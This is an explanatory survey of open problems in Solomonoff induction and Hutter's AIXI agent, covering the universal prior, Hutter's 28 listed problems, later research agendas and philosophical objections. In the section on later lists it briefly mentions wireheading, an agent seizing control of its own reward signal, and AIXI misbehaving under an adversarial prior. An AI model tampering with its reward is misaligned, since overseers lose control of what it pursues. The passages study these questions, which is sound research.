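# Open problems in universal induction and universal artificial intelligence

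## What is universal AI, and which problems did it leave open?

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward in an unknown world, and the wider theory is called universal artificial intelligence. No computer can run the predictor or the agent exactly, so researchers study them as ideals.

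Researchers have listed the field's open problems several times. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) has the fullest list, with 28 questions, most of which go back to Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Understanding these questions requires the basic theory, which starts from the idea that a program can serve as a hypothesis.

### Programs as hypotheses

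An intelligence test might ask for the continuation of 1, 4, 9, 16. One program prints the square numbers forever, another prints those four numbers and then endless zeros, and infinitely many others also fit the data. Solomonoff kept all the programs that fit, as the Greek philosopher Epicurus advised doing with explanations that agree with the evidence. Solomonoff also gave shorter programs more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor.

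Length has a meaning only relative to a computer. Fix a reference machine U, a universal computer that can run any program when it receives the program as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, which bears the name of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the number of bits in p. A million ones in a row have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, since nothing much shorter than the list of outcomes reproduces them. A different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates from one machine's language into the other's. This constant can be large, and it is the source of one of the hardest problems below. K is also incomputable.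 To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know which shorter programs run for ever without producing x, and no general method decides that.

Solomonoff turned length into probability by an imagined experiment. Feed the reference machine fair coin flips in place of a program and watch what it prints. Any given program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the probability that the output begins with x is

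M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x.

In the universal prior M, each program counts only up to the last bit that the machine reads before it has printed x. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to M(x) and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short programs dominate and M(x) is close to 2^(−K(x)). The predicted probability that the symbol b comes after x is M(xb)/M(x).

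Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Their share of the probability goes to no continuation, so M(x0) + M(x1) is smaller than M(x). An assignment of probabilities that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. For example, suppose that M(00) = 0.30, M(000) = 0.20 and M(001) = 0.06. The missing 0.04 belongs to programs that print 00 and nothing more. After 00, the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 are 0.67 and 0.20, which sum to 0.87. Dividing each by that sum gives the predictions of the normalised M, 0.77 and 0.23.

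M is lower semicomputable, meaning that a computer can approximate it from below, but normalising M removes this property. To approximate M(x), the computer runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p has printed x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x), though nobody can tell at any moment how much is still missing. This method fails for the normalised M because its denominator rises along with its numerator.

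M has a second form, closer to ordinary statistics. A Bayes mixture is a weighted average of hypotheses ν:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability of data beginning with x under hypothesis ν, and w(ν) is the weight of ν before any data arrive. Averaging over all lower semicomputable semimeasures with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) gives M again, up to a constant factor. This class contains every computable probability distribution, so the hypotheses include random processes as well as fixed rules. A biased coin, for instance, is represented by programs that contain the bias and use further random input bits to generate the tosses.

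A mixture small enough to calculate by hand shows the effect of the weights. The data are bits, and there are three hypotheses. "Fair coin" gives every bit probability 1/2 and has weight 1/2. "All ones" has weight 1/4. "Alternating", for the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, has weight 1/8. The weights sum to 7/8, less than 1, so this mixture is also a semimeasure. If the actual sequence is the alternating one, the mixture gives its first bit, 1, probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 = 5/8, and the 0 that follows eliminates "all ones". The log loss at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to the bit that occurred.

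| Next bit | ξ of the data so far | Probability of this bit | Log loss | Total loss | Weight of "alternating" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1/5 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/16 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 2.42 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 5/32 | 5/6 | 0.26 | 2.68 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 9/64 | 9/10 | 0.15 | 2.83 | 8/9 |
| 0 | 17/128 | 17/18 | 0.08 | 2.91 | 16/17 |

The total creeps towards 3 bits and never passes it. The reason is short. No term in the sum for ξ is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ w(i) · νᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

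−log ξ(x) ≤ −log νᵢ(x) − log w(i).

The left side is the total log loss of the mixture, and −log νᵢ(x) is the total log loss of hypothesis i. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log w(i), however long the data run. This bound is 1 bit for the fair coin, 2 for "all ones" and 3 for "alternating". It holds whether or not hypothesis i is true. If the data had begun 1, 0, 0, only the fair coin would have been consistent with them, with a loss of 3 bits compared with 4 for the mixture.

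For M the weight of ν is 2^(−K(ν)), so the extra loss is at most K(ν) bits plus a constant. In 1978 Solomonoff drew a convergence theorem from this. Suppose that a computable distribution μ generates the sequence. On average over the sequences that μ produces, the extra loss of M at each step (in natural logarithms) is at least the squared distance between the two predictions. Since the total extra loss has a ceiling, so has the total squared distance:

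Σₜ E [ Σ_b ( M(b | past) − μ(b | past) )² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 + constant

An infinite sum of non-negative terms is finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities with probability one. For example, suppose the data are binary and μ has a complexity of 100 bits. Ignoring the constant, the right-hand side is about 69. An error of 0.1 in the probability of the next bit adds 0.02 to the sum, so errors of at least that size occur at fewer than 3,500 steps on average over the whole infinite future. The same M satisfies the bound for every computable μ, but the theorem does not cover incomputable sources. Because it limits only the sum of the errors, an occasional bad prediction can still occur at a late step.

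### From prediction to action

Unlike a predictor, an agent acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. In Hutter's setting, the agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent performs an action aₖ and receives a percept, made up of an observation oₖ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other move. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the latest action. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected future reward there, either summed up to a last cycle m or summed with later rewards discounted.

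When the agent knows its environment, the best policy is a matter of calculation, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s. Hutter put a universal mixture in the place of the known environment. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the curly brackets contain the quantity over which each maximum or sum runs, and q runs over the programs with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

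The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that represents a possible world, with the agent's actions as input and percepts as output. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that reproduce the percepts received so far and would then produce one particular future. This sum is the universal prior, now conditioned on the agent's actions. Programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. The total reward in that future is to the left of the sum. The sums over oₖrₖ to oₘrₘ average over the possible future percepts, while the maxima pick the best action at each cycle. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent will choose each later action only after it has seen the earlier percepts. The "arg max" in front selects the first action of the best plan. The agent performs this action, receives a percept, and repeats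 the calculation.

An example shows why the alternation matters. Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, with weights 4/32 and 1/32. Under both, the action "left" yields a reward of 1. The action "right" yields 0 under the short program and 4 under the long one. With one cycle remaining, "left" scores 5/32 and "right" scores 4/32, so AIXI chooses "left". With two cycles remaining, the best plan that starts with "left" scores 10/32. Starting with "right" reveals which program is the true one. If it is the short one, the agent switches to "left" and collects 1 in total. If it is the long one, the agent repeats "right" and collects 8. The score is (4 × 1 + 1 × 8)/32 = 12/32, so AIXI chooses "right". AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploration. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google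 DeepMind, AIXI explores where it expects the knowledge to be useful and stops once it is certain enough.

AIXI is optimal by construction in that no other agent has a higher average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues caution that it does not achieve the highest reward in every environment. How much this optimality matters depends on how good the weights are. In 2009 Hutter wrote that the theory had solved the conceptual problems of AI and left "only" computational ones. In the same paper, he conceded that a convincing notion of optimality was lacking and that the convergence results were much weaker for agents than for predictors. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his claim, and his list of problems is the better guide to where the theory stood.

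### Hutter's 28 problems

Of the 28 questions on the list, twelve concern induction, nine the optimality of AIXI, four its uniqueness, and three the definition of intelligence. Hutter ranked them all by importance, by the time a solution would take, and by difficulty. The table follows his order of importance. In the time column, 1 is the most time-consuming problem, and in the difficulty column, 1 is the hardest. In his labels, 4 marks induction, 5 optimality, 6 uniqueness and 7 intelligence.

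| Importance | Label | Problem | Time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5j | Grain of truth: can universal agents learn to predict one another? | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4h | Which universal machines are "natural" reference machines? | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7b | A practical intelligence test with bounded resources | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 5a | What does universal optimality mean? | 17 | 12 |
| 5 | 7c | Experiments with a computable test, for example against IQ scores | 5 | 25 |
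| 6 | 4b | Black ravens: why does a white shoe seem to confirm that all ravens are black? | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4f | Comparison with other theories of confirmation; continuous hypotheses; prior knowledge | 23 | 21 |
| 8 | 4l | Does AIXI predict sequences as well as M does? | 16 | 6 |
| 9 | 5d | Which aspects of intelligence, such as creativity or planning, does AIXI provably have? | 3 | 23 |
| 10 | 5f | Speed of convergence when the agent looks ever further ahead | 20 | 15 |
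| 11 | 5i | Can AIXI cope with complex but irrelevant observations? | 12 | 16 |
| 12 | 4a | Zero prior: how can a finite sample confirm a universal law? | 27 | 26 |
| 13 | 4c | Grue: why prefer "green" to "green until 2020, then blue"? | 6 | 10 |
| 14 | 4d | Priors that stay the same under a change of parameters | 22 | 20 |
| 15 | 4e | Old evidence: can facts support a theory that came after them? | 28 | 27 |
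| 16 | 4g | Can M predict the regular bits of an otherwise incomputable sequence? | 24 | 11 |
| 17 | 5c | Optimality results for general Bayes mixtures | 8 | 13 |
| 18 | 6a | A rival agent that combines the advice of experts | 10 | 8 |
| 19 | 6b | A variant in which the agent's own actions are random variables | 19 | 14 |
| 20 | 5g | Comparison with standard reinforcement learning algorithms | 11 | 28 |
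| 21 | 5h | Do known properties survive when posteriors replace priors? | 21 | 18 |
| 22 | 4j | Mixtures over other classes, and other concepts of convergence | 15 | 17 |
| 23 | 5b | Performance bounds for restricted classes of environments | 7 | 7 |
| 24 | 6c | An axiomatic characterisation of AIXI | 9 | 2 |
| 25 | 7a | Comparison of the formal measure of intelligence with other tests | 26 | 19 |
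| 26 | 4i | Convergence on every individually random sequence | 14 | 5 |
| 27 | 4k | Lower bounds on the errors of M and of normalised M | 25 | 22 |
| 28 | 6d | Dependence on horizon, action and observation spaces, and machine | 18 | 24 |

The grain of truth problem comes first because it breaks an assumption behind most of the results above. When two AIXIs play a game against each other, each averages over computable worlds, but neither AIXI is computable, so a world that contains one of them is missing from the other's mixture. That world has weight w = 0, so −log w is infinite and the bound no longer limits the extra loss. Hutter called this the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems, and thought a satisfactory solution would be worth a Nobel prize or a Turing award.

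The problem in second place, finding a natural universal machine, concerns the constant in K. Anyone can make an absurd hypothesis look simple by designing a universal machine on which a one-bit program encodes it. Every theorem above still holds on such a machine, with a large enough constant. Hutter hoped to find a class of machines with enough good properties to be called "natural", or even a single best machine, and expected a proper solution to remove one of the two most important criticisms of the field.

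About half of the induction group consists of old puzzles from the philosophy of science, such as the raven paradox and the puzzle of whether emeralds are green or "grue". Hutter had argued in 2007 that Solomonoff's theory overcomes them. He did not expect his arguments to convince scientists yet, and wanted at least one generally accessible article on each puzzle. That may be why the raven paradox tops his ranking by time, even though it looks like a small matter of logic.

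Hutter's rankings are rough and do not always agree with his text. He described the meaning of optimality (5a) as the most important and probably the hardest of the optimality questions, but he ranked the grain of truth problem above it in both importance and difficulty, and he also ranked the question about restricted classes of environments (5b) as harder. Problem 6d, which he ranked last, includes the dependence on the machine, but he treated that question separately as 4h and ranked it second. The last place therefore applies only to the agent's horizon (how far ahead it counts rewards) and the sets of actions and observations. He expected AIXI to be essentially independent of all these choices but said that nobody had proved it.

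No item on the list concerns an agent that is part of the world it models. The formula obscures this issue because AIXI appears in the world program q only as a string of actions a₁…aₘ supplied from outside. The program q doesn't have to run the agent, supply it with memory or power, or keep it physically intact. The closest item is the grain of truth problem, but that difficulty comes from other agents. The list also has no item about an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. The 2009 paper mentions safety only in its closing remark that the benefit to society depends on benevolent use.

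### The later lists

Jan Leike wrote his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), under Hutter's supervision at the Australian National University. The thesis gives no numbered list of open problems. Leike regarded Solomonoff induction as a complete theoretical solution to learning, given unlimited computation, and held that it resolves the raven paradox and the puzzle of the grue emeralds. But he concluded that the general question of how to act optimally "remains open". He showed that an unlucky or adversarial prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically, which contradicts Hutter's hope that the choice of universal Turing machine would hardly matter. He also presented a formal solution to Hutter's item 5j using reflective oracles, which are randomised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. He identified the mathematical properties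 of these oracles as a new area of research.

The most visible additions in the thesis are topics from AI safety. Leike listed self-reflection, self-modification, manipulation of an agent's memory, questions of identity, and wireheading, in which an agent changes its reward mechanism to always give the maximum reward. Most of these topics make sense only if the environment can alter the agent. Leike called the basic picture, in which an agent and an environment exchange actions and percepts, the "dualistic agent model". Hutter had left this assumption unstated in his list.

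The next survey of the field was *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), a textbook for students near the end of a first degree. They describe it as both a prequel to the 2005 book and a sequel that covers twenty years of progress. Some of the open problems had grown into subjects with their own chapters. Multi-agent settings, feature reinforcement learning and AGI safety each have one. Feature reinforcement learning is Hutter's method for compressing a long history into a few useful states, which he had mentioned in 2009 under the problem of irrelevant observations. Three chapters cover approximations and computation, which the 2009 list had mostly set aside. The definition of intelligence, which had its own group of problems in 2009, does not have a chapter. In the forum thread *new intro textbook on aixi*, a commenter who works with Hutter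 found the book less optimistic about convergence than its predecessor, because Leike's negative results had come in between. The commenter also pointed out that the book includes work by Laurent Orseau on embedded agents.

Researchers have since posted narrower, more mathematical questions online. One is exactly how incomputable AIXI is, and how much less incomputable its near-optimal approximations are. Another is how to define expected reward under a semimeasure, where the probabilities of an event's parts can add up to less than the probability of the event. The standard theory of integrals does not cover this case, but the usual way of constructing an integral seems to carry over, at least for rewards that are never negative. Other questions concern whether M, in a world far too complex to learn in full, would still learn the simple parts, such as a video game running on a computer somewhere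 in that world, and treat the rest as noise. Researchers are also interested in agents that maximise some other utility function instead of a reward signal, and in what a person could safely achieve by consulting the universal prior as an oracle. Some of these questions refine the 2009 list, since the video game example is related to item 4g. Embedded agents are now a separate topic, but it still lacks a set of precise mathematical problems.

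In July 2026 AIXI Labs, a new non-profit for AI safety research, published four open questions when it announced its founding. Its core team consists of its founder Cole Wyeth, research director Hutter, and researcher Aram Ebtekar. One question is how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve, which has no counterpart in Hutter's 2009 list. Another is how limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for simple hypotheses. Hutter's list had discussed bounded resources mainly in connection with intelligence tests.

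The other two questions come from items that Hutter ranked near the bottom. One is how an ideal predictor should normalise the universal prior. The closest item on Hutter's list is 4k, which was 27th of 28. The leak in M is a nuisance for a predictor, but the choice of how to handle it matters more for an agent, because someone must decide what reward to expect in the futures that the leaked probability represents. The other question, which continues item 4j, ranked 22nd, is whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff induction. A program can approximate a limit-computable predictor through guesses that converge but may rise and fall along the way. The two problems at the top of Hutter's ranking are absent, but AIXI Labs offers its four questions as examples, so the omission does not mean that its researchers consider those problems closed.

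## Does Solomonoff induction solve the problem of induction?

Every prediction from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respect. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify this assumption. Logic cannot justify it, because the sun could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot either, because an argument from the past success of induction to its future success is itself inductive. Hume concluded that people reason this way out of custom and cannot help it.

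In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) argued that Solomonoff's theory solves, avoids or at least eases many of the philosophical problems of induction. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) went further and suggested that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is now solved. Solomonoff did formalise induction by writing down a precise rule for it, but Hume wanted a reason to trust such a rule.

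Those who say Solomonoff induction solves the problem appeal to the convergence theorem, whose proof is purely mathematical and so does not rely on the past success of induction. But the theorem assumes that some computable distribution generates the data, which no finite amount of data can establish. Rathmanner and Hutter support this assumption by pointing out that every known physical system is computable, but that is a generalisation from experience, so Hume's question applies to it as well.

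They also deny that the theory presupposes a uniform nature. After n observations x, the expected total error still to come (again a sum of squared distances) is at most

(K(μ | x) + K(n)) · ln 2 + constant

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ on a machine that can also read x. Suppose that the data consist of one image, repeated forever, and that a description of the image takes a million bits. Before the first observation, the bound on the total error is about 690,000. After it, the bound is small, because a short program can copy the image from x. If the future breaks with the past, K(μ | x) stays large and the guarantee is weak. Uniformity is therefore a quantity in the bound and not a premise, but the computability of μ remains a premise.

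### The puzzles of confirmation

Hutter's case rests mainly on a series of problems in other theories of induction. The first is the zero prior problem. Suppose we treat ravens as random draws from a very large population, in which an unknown share θ is black, and start with a uniform prior on θ. After we observe n ravens, all black, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is black. The hypothesis that all ravens are black corresponds to the single point θ = 1, and a uniform density gives any single point probability 0. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by a factor, so the hypothesis keeps probability 0 however many black ravens we observe.

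The philosopher Patrick Maher tried to avoid the problem by assuming a finite population. Rathmanner and Hutter calculated that if there are a million ravens and the first thousand are black, the probability that all are black is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, far below what any scientist would accept.

A better remedy is to put some probability on the point itself. Let θ = 1 have a prior probability of 0.01, and spread the other 0.99 uniformly. If all ravens are black, a run of n black ravens has probability 1. Under the uniform part, it has probability 1/(n + 1). Bayes' rule then gives

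P(all black | n black ravens) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 100).

| Black ravens seen | Next one black, uniform prior | All black, uniform prior | All black, with a point mass of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.99 |

Other values of θ, such as 1/2 for a fair coin or 1/6 for a face of a die, should also get positive weight. The universal prior gives every computable value a positive weight, 2^(−K(θ)). It cannot do so for all real numbers, because uncountably many positive weights never have a finite sum. M also works without the assumption of random draws. If any computable process generates the observations and never produces a non-black raven, M's probability for "all ravens are black" tends to 1.

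This solves the zero prior problem, although convergence is very slow. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the remaining doubt that all ravens are black shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. This is because a short program can print black ravens up to observation 10^(10^10), an enormous number with a short description, and then print a white one. The program's shortness gives it substantial weight, and no feasible amount of evidence eliminates it. The doubt that the next raven is black shrinks much faster, roughly as 2^(−K(n)), which is below 1/n for most n. It rises again whenever n has a short description, so M gives a non-black raven more probability after 2^20 ravens than after a similar number with no short description. Hutter found this odd but not absurd, and gave the example of the software failures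 that people expected on 1 January 2000.

Carl Hempel's raven paradox starts from Nicod's criterion, the rule that seeing an F that is also a G raises the probability that all Fs are Gs. A green apple is a non-black thing that is not a raven, so by this rule it supports "all non-black things are non-ravens". That statement is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black", so the apple seems to be evidence for that as well. Many Bayesians accept this conclusion and add that the evidence is extremely weak, because there are so many more non-black things than ravens.

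In 2011 Rathmanner and Hutter left open whether M gives the right amount of support to each kind of observation. Leike and Hutter later rejected Nicod's criterion itself. They constructed a universal prior with almost all of its weight on three sequences:

- non-black non-ravens forever (weight 1/2)
- black ravens forever (weight 1/4)
- one black raven, then non-black ravens forever (weight just under 1/4).

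"All ravens are black" is true in the first two sequences, so it starts with a probability of about 75%. A black raven as the first observation eliminates the first sequence and leaves the other two about equal, so the probability falls to about 50%. An example by the statistician I. J. Good makes the same point without any special machine. One possible world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world as in the first. With even odds at the start, drawing a black raven therefore lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) argues more generally that, without restrictions on background knowledge, every rule of induction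 has counterexamples.

Leike and Hutter also proved that such drops are not limited to one machine. On any computable sequence without a non-black raven, M's belief that all ravens are black falls infinitely often. This happens because of the leak in M, which comes from programs that print the history so far and then nothing more. These programs never print a non-black raven, so they count in favour of the hypothesis until the next observation eliminates them. Under the normalised M, which has no leak, the belief falls only finitely often and rises at every later step.

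Without Nicod's criterion, the argument for the paradox fails, but its conclusion still partly holds. The theorem about the normalised M covers every computable sequence without a non-black raven, including an endless sequence of green apples. From some step on, each green apple therefore raises the probability that all ravens are black. For randomly drawn observations, Leike and Hutter could not determine even whether the probability rises or falls, which may depend on the reference machine and on the draws. The puzzle about the strength of the evidence is still open.

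In Nelson Goodman's grue puzzle, two hypotheses fit every emerald seen so far. One is that all emeralds are green, and the other is that they are green until the end of 2050 and blue afterwards. The first looks simpler, and its program is shorter in any ordinary programming language. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the second program is shorter on a "gruesome" reference machine. Suppose that on such a machine the green-then-blue program is 1 bit long and the always-green program is 20 bits long. The green-then-blue hypothesis then starts with 2^19, or about 524,000, times the weight of the always-green hypothesis. Seeing green emeralds before 2051 does not change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

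Hutter responds to machine dependence by treating all existing scientific knowledge as earlier data, after which reasonable machines should give similar predictions. But restricting the claim to reasonable machines already excludes the gruesome machine. The universal prior therefore solves the grue puzzle only if we have independent grounds for choosing a machine, and attempts to find such grounds have been inconclusive.

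The next puzzle is that someone who knows nothing about θ might use a uniform prior, but the resulting probabilities depend on how the population is described. A uniform prior on θ gives θ < 1/4 a probability of 1/4, while a uniform prior on √θ gives the same event, √θ < 1/2, a probability of 1/2. Regrouping the observations also changes the probabilities. With a uniform prior over the shares of black, white and coloured ravens, the probability that more than half are black is 1/4, but it rises to 1/2 if the only categories are black and non-black.

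Under the universal prior, translating one description into another changes K by at most about the length of the translation program, and changes the weights by at most a corresponding factor. Hutter called the prior invariant up to a constant because squaring and taking square roots need only short programs. However, a 10-bit translation can still change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Hutter's answer therefore holds for long-run questions but is only approximate for small samples.

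The last puzzle is old evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity. A Bayesian is supposed to fix the hypotheses and their priors before seeing the data, so it is unclear what prior the new theory should get and whether the old fact can support it. The universal mixture contains every computable hypothesis from the beginning and gives each one a prior of 2^(−K), regardless of when somebody thinks of it. A theory that has the data built in must be about as complex as the data, so its prior is low.

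This works for the ideal predictor, which has no new theories to discover. For scientists, Rathmanner and Hutter recommend giving a new theory its universal prior and then updating it on all the old evidence. This is sensible, but the prior depends on K, which nobody can compute, and the length of the shortest known formulation gives only an upper bound on K. The prior also depends on the reference machine, as in the grue case.

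### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published a more fundamental objection in 1963, directed at Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which sought a formal method for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Putnam argued that such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He proved that no method meets both requirements.

For any computable predictor p, we can build a computable sequence that p never learns to predict. We choose the sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we calculate the probability that p gives to a 1. If it is below 1/2, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The sequence is computable because p is. Since p never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, its log loss is at least one bit at every step, whereas a program that prints the sequence has no loss.

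The fatal sequence can be very simple. For Laplace's rule, it alternates between 0 and 1. The rule starts by assigning probability 1/2 to a 1, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 is now 1/3, so the next bit is 1. This brings the probability back to 1/2, so the following bit is 0, and the alternation continues. Adding "alternating" to the hypotheses improves the predictor, but it is still computable, so it has a fatal sequence of its own.

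Putnam's argument does not apply to M, because M is not computable. Its defenders add that M is close to computable, since a computer can approximate it from below (that is, M is lower semicomputable). The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures also contains its own universal mixture, whereas Putnam's argument shows that the class of computable measures does not. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a chapter that draws on his 2018 dissertation, replies that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable, even though M is. Each prediction is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x), and Leike and Hutter proved this result about the ratio in 2015.

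Sterkenburg's proof is a second diagonal argument. Suppose a computer could approximate M's predictions from below. It could then search for a run of ones after which the approximation shows a probability above 1/2 for another 1. The search must succeed, because the sequence of all ones is computable and M learns it. The computer writes down that run of ones, then a 0, then searches for another run with the same property, and continues this way forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1 just before each of its infinitely many 0s. This contradicts M's convergence on every computable sequence.

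Solomonoff induction's predictions are only limit computable, so a later approximation can be worse than an earlier one. Sterkenburg adds that moving to the class of all limit-computable predictors does not help, because Putnam's original argument applies there too, using an imaginary device that decides whether any program halts. Similar arguments work at every higher level.

Anyone who uses M must eventually stop calculating and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the procedure cannot be carried out. One could give up the demand for computability, but Sterkenburg points out that a plain mixture of all computable distributions would then do just as well as M. The mixture converges for every computable source, and because it is an ordinary probability distribution, it does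 not leak probability as M does.

### Does simplicity do any work?

Rathmanner and Hutter see M as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. Their argument starts by treating all programs of a given length, say 100 bits, as equally likely. A program that needs only its first 10 bits occurs 2^90 times among them, because the remaining bits can be anything, while a program that needs 20 bits occurs only 2^80 times. A preference for short programs thus seems to follow from giving all programs of the same length equal probability.

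Sterkenburg doubts this on two grounds. First, a biased coin can produce the same class of universal priors as a fair one. If the random bits come from a coin that shows 1 nine times out of ten, a program's weight depends on its number of ones as well as its length, yet with suitable machines the resulting priors are the same. Second, the convergence theorem uses only the fact that every hypothesis has a positive weight. In the small mixture of the previous section, reversing the weights of the three hypotheses reverses their bounds, but the mixture still converges.

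Hutter's 2007 paper gives a partial answer. For any other computable way of assigning weights, the bound for a source μ is at best a constant number of bits lower than K(μ), so weighting by program length is worse than any fixed alternative by at most this constant. But the constant depends on the alternative's complexity on the reference machine and can be arbitrarily large. The result shows that preferring short programs is safe in the long run, but it doesn't show that the world is more likely to be simple.

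### Approximations and Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for systems that do induction. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which an exhaustive search would find. No computer can complete that search, but chess programs play well by approximating it. Similarly, one can approximate M by limiting the length and running time of the programs it sums over.

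The comparison is imperfect because chess has one standard of perfect play, while there are infinitely many universal priors. Sterkenburg shows that for any computable prediction method, however poor, some choice of reference machine and time limit makes it an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Every approximation also loses convergence for all computable sources, the property that made the ideal attractive. He thinks all that remains is the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

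Neth turns these points into a dilemma. Defenders answer the objection that M depends on the choice of machine by saying that universal priors for different machines converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. They answer the objection that M is incomputable by saying that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that a defender cannot use both replies, because the approximations need not converge to one another.

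David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two priors converge if any event with positive probability under one also has positive probability under the other. Universal priors meet this condition because each is at least a constant fraction of every other. Computable priors can violate it because, by Putnam's argument, each gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and another prior may give that sequence positive probability.

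Laplace's rule again provides an example. Suppose one predictor uses only the rule, and a second gives half its weight to the rule and half to the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The second predictor thus gives the alternating sequence a prior probability of 1/2. If that sequence occurs, the second predictor becomes almost certain of each next bit, while the first never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Their predictions therefore diverge as data accumulate.

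One could admit only approximations that agree on which events are possible, but they would then all exclude the same computable sequences in advance. The universal prior was meant to avoid this kind of assumption about the world. One could also reply that M is the agent's real prior and the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since everything it does follows from computable processes. He concedes that this depends on what it means to have a prior, which he leaves open. His dilemma undermines the claim that M offers real reasoners an objective prior, but it does not affect M as a mathematical ideal, or Bayesians who regard every prior as a personal starting point.

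### Optimality without assumptions about nature

Another defence does not assume that nature is computable. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, was not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. This defence assumes only that the competing predictors are computable. By the bound from the previous section, M's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of a computable predictor p by at most K(p) bits plus a constant. For example, M predicts a coin with an incomputable bias almost as well as Laplace's rule does, since the rule is a short program.

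This resembles an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does. Sterkenburg considers the bound for M more promising than Reichenbach's own version, but finds that Putnam's argument blocks it too. If the possible methods are the computable ones, M is not among them, so the bound shows that a method nobody can use would do about as well as any of the possible methods.

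The philosopher Gerhard Schurz avoids this difficulty by setting a weaker goal. In his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, he defends meta-induction, a strategy that weights the predictions of the available methods by their past success. The number of methods is finite, so the strategy is computable if every method is. Its guarantees come from the mathematics of prediction with expert advice, which also covers Bayes mixtures. On any sequence, a Bayes mixture of 1,000 methods with equal starting weights has a total log loss at most 10 bits greater than that of the best method.

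Putnam's argument still yields a sequence on which the mixture loses at least one bit per step. But because of the 10-bit limit, each of the 1,000 methods must lose almost as much on that sequence, so none does noticeably better than guessing. The mixture therefore does badly only when all 1,000 methods do. M has a stronger guarantee, which covers every computable method, but nobody can run it.

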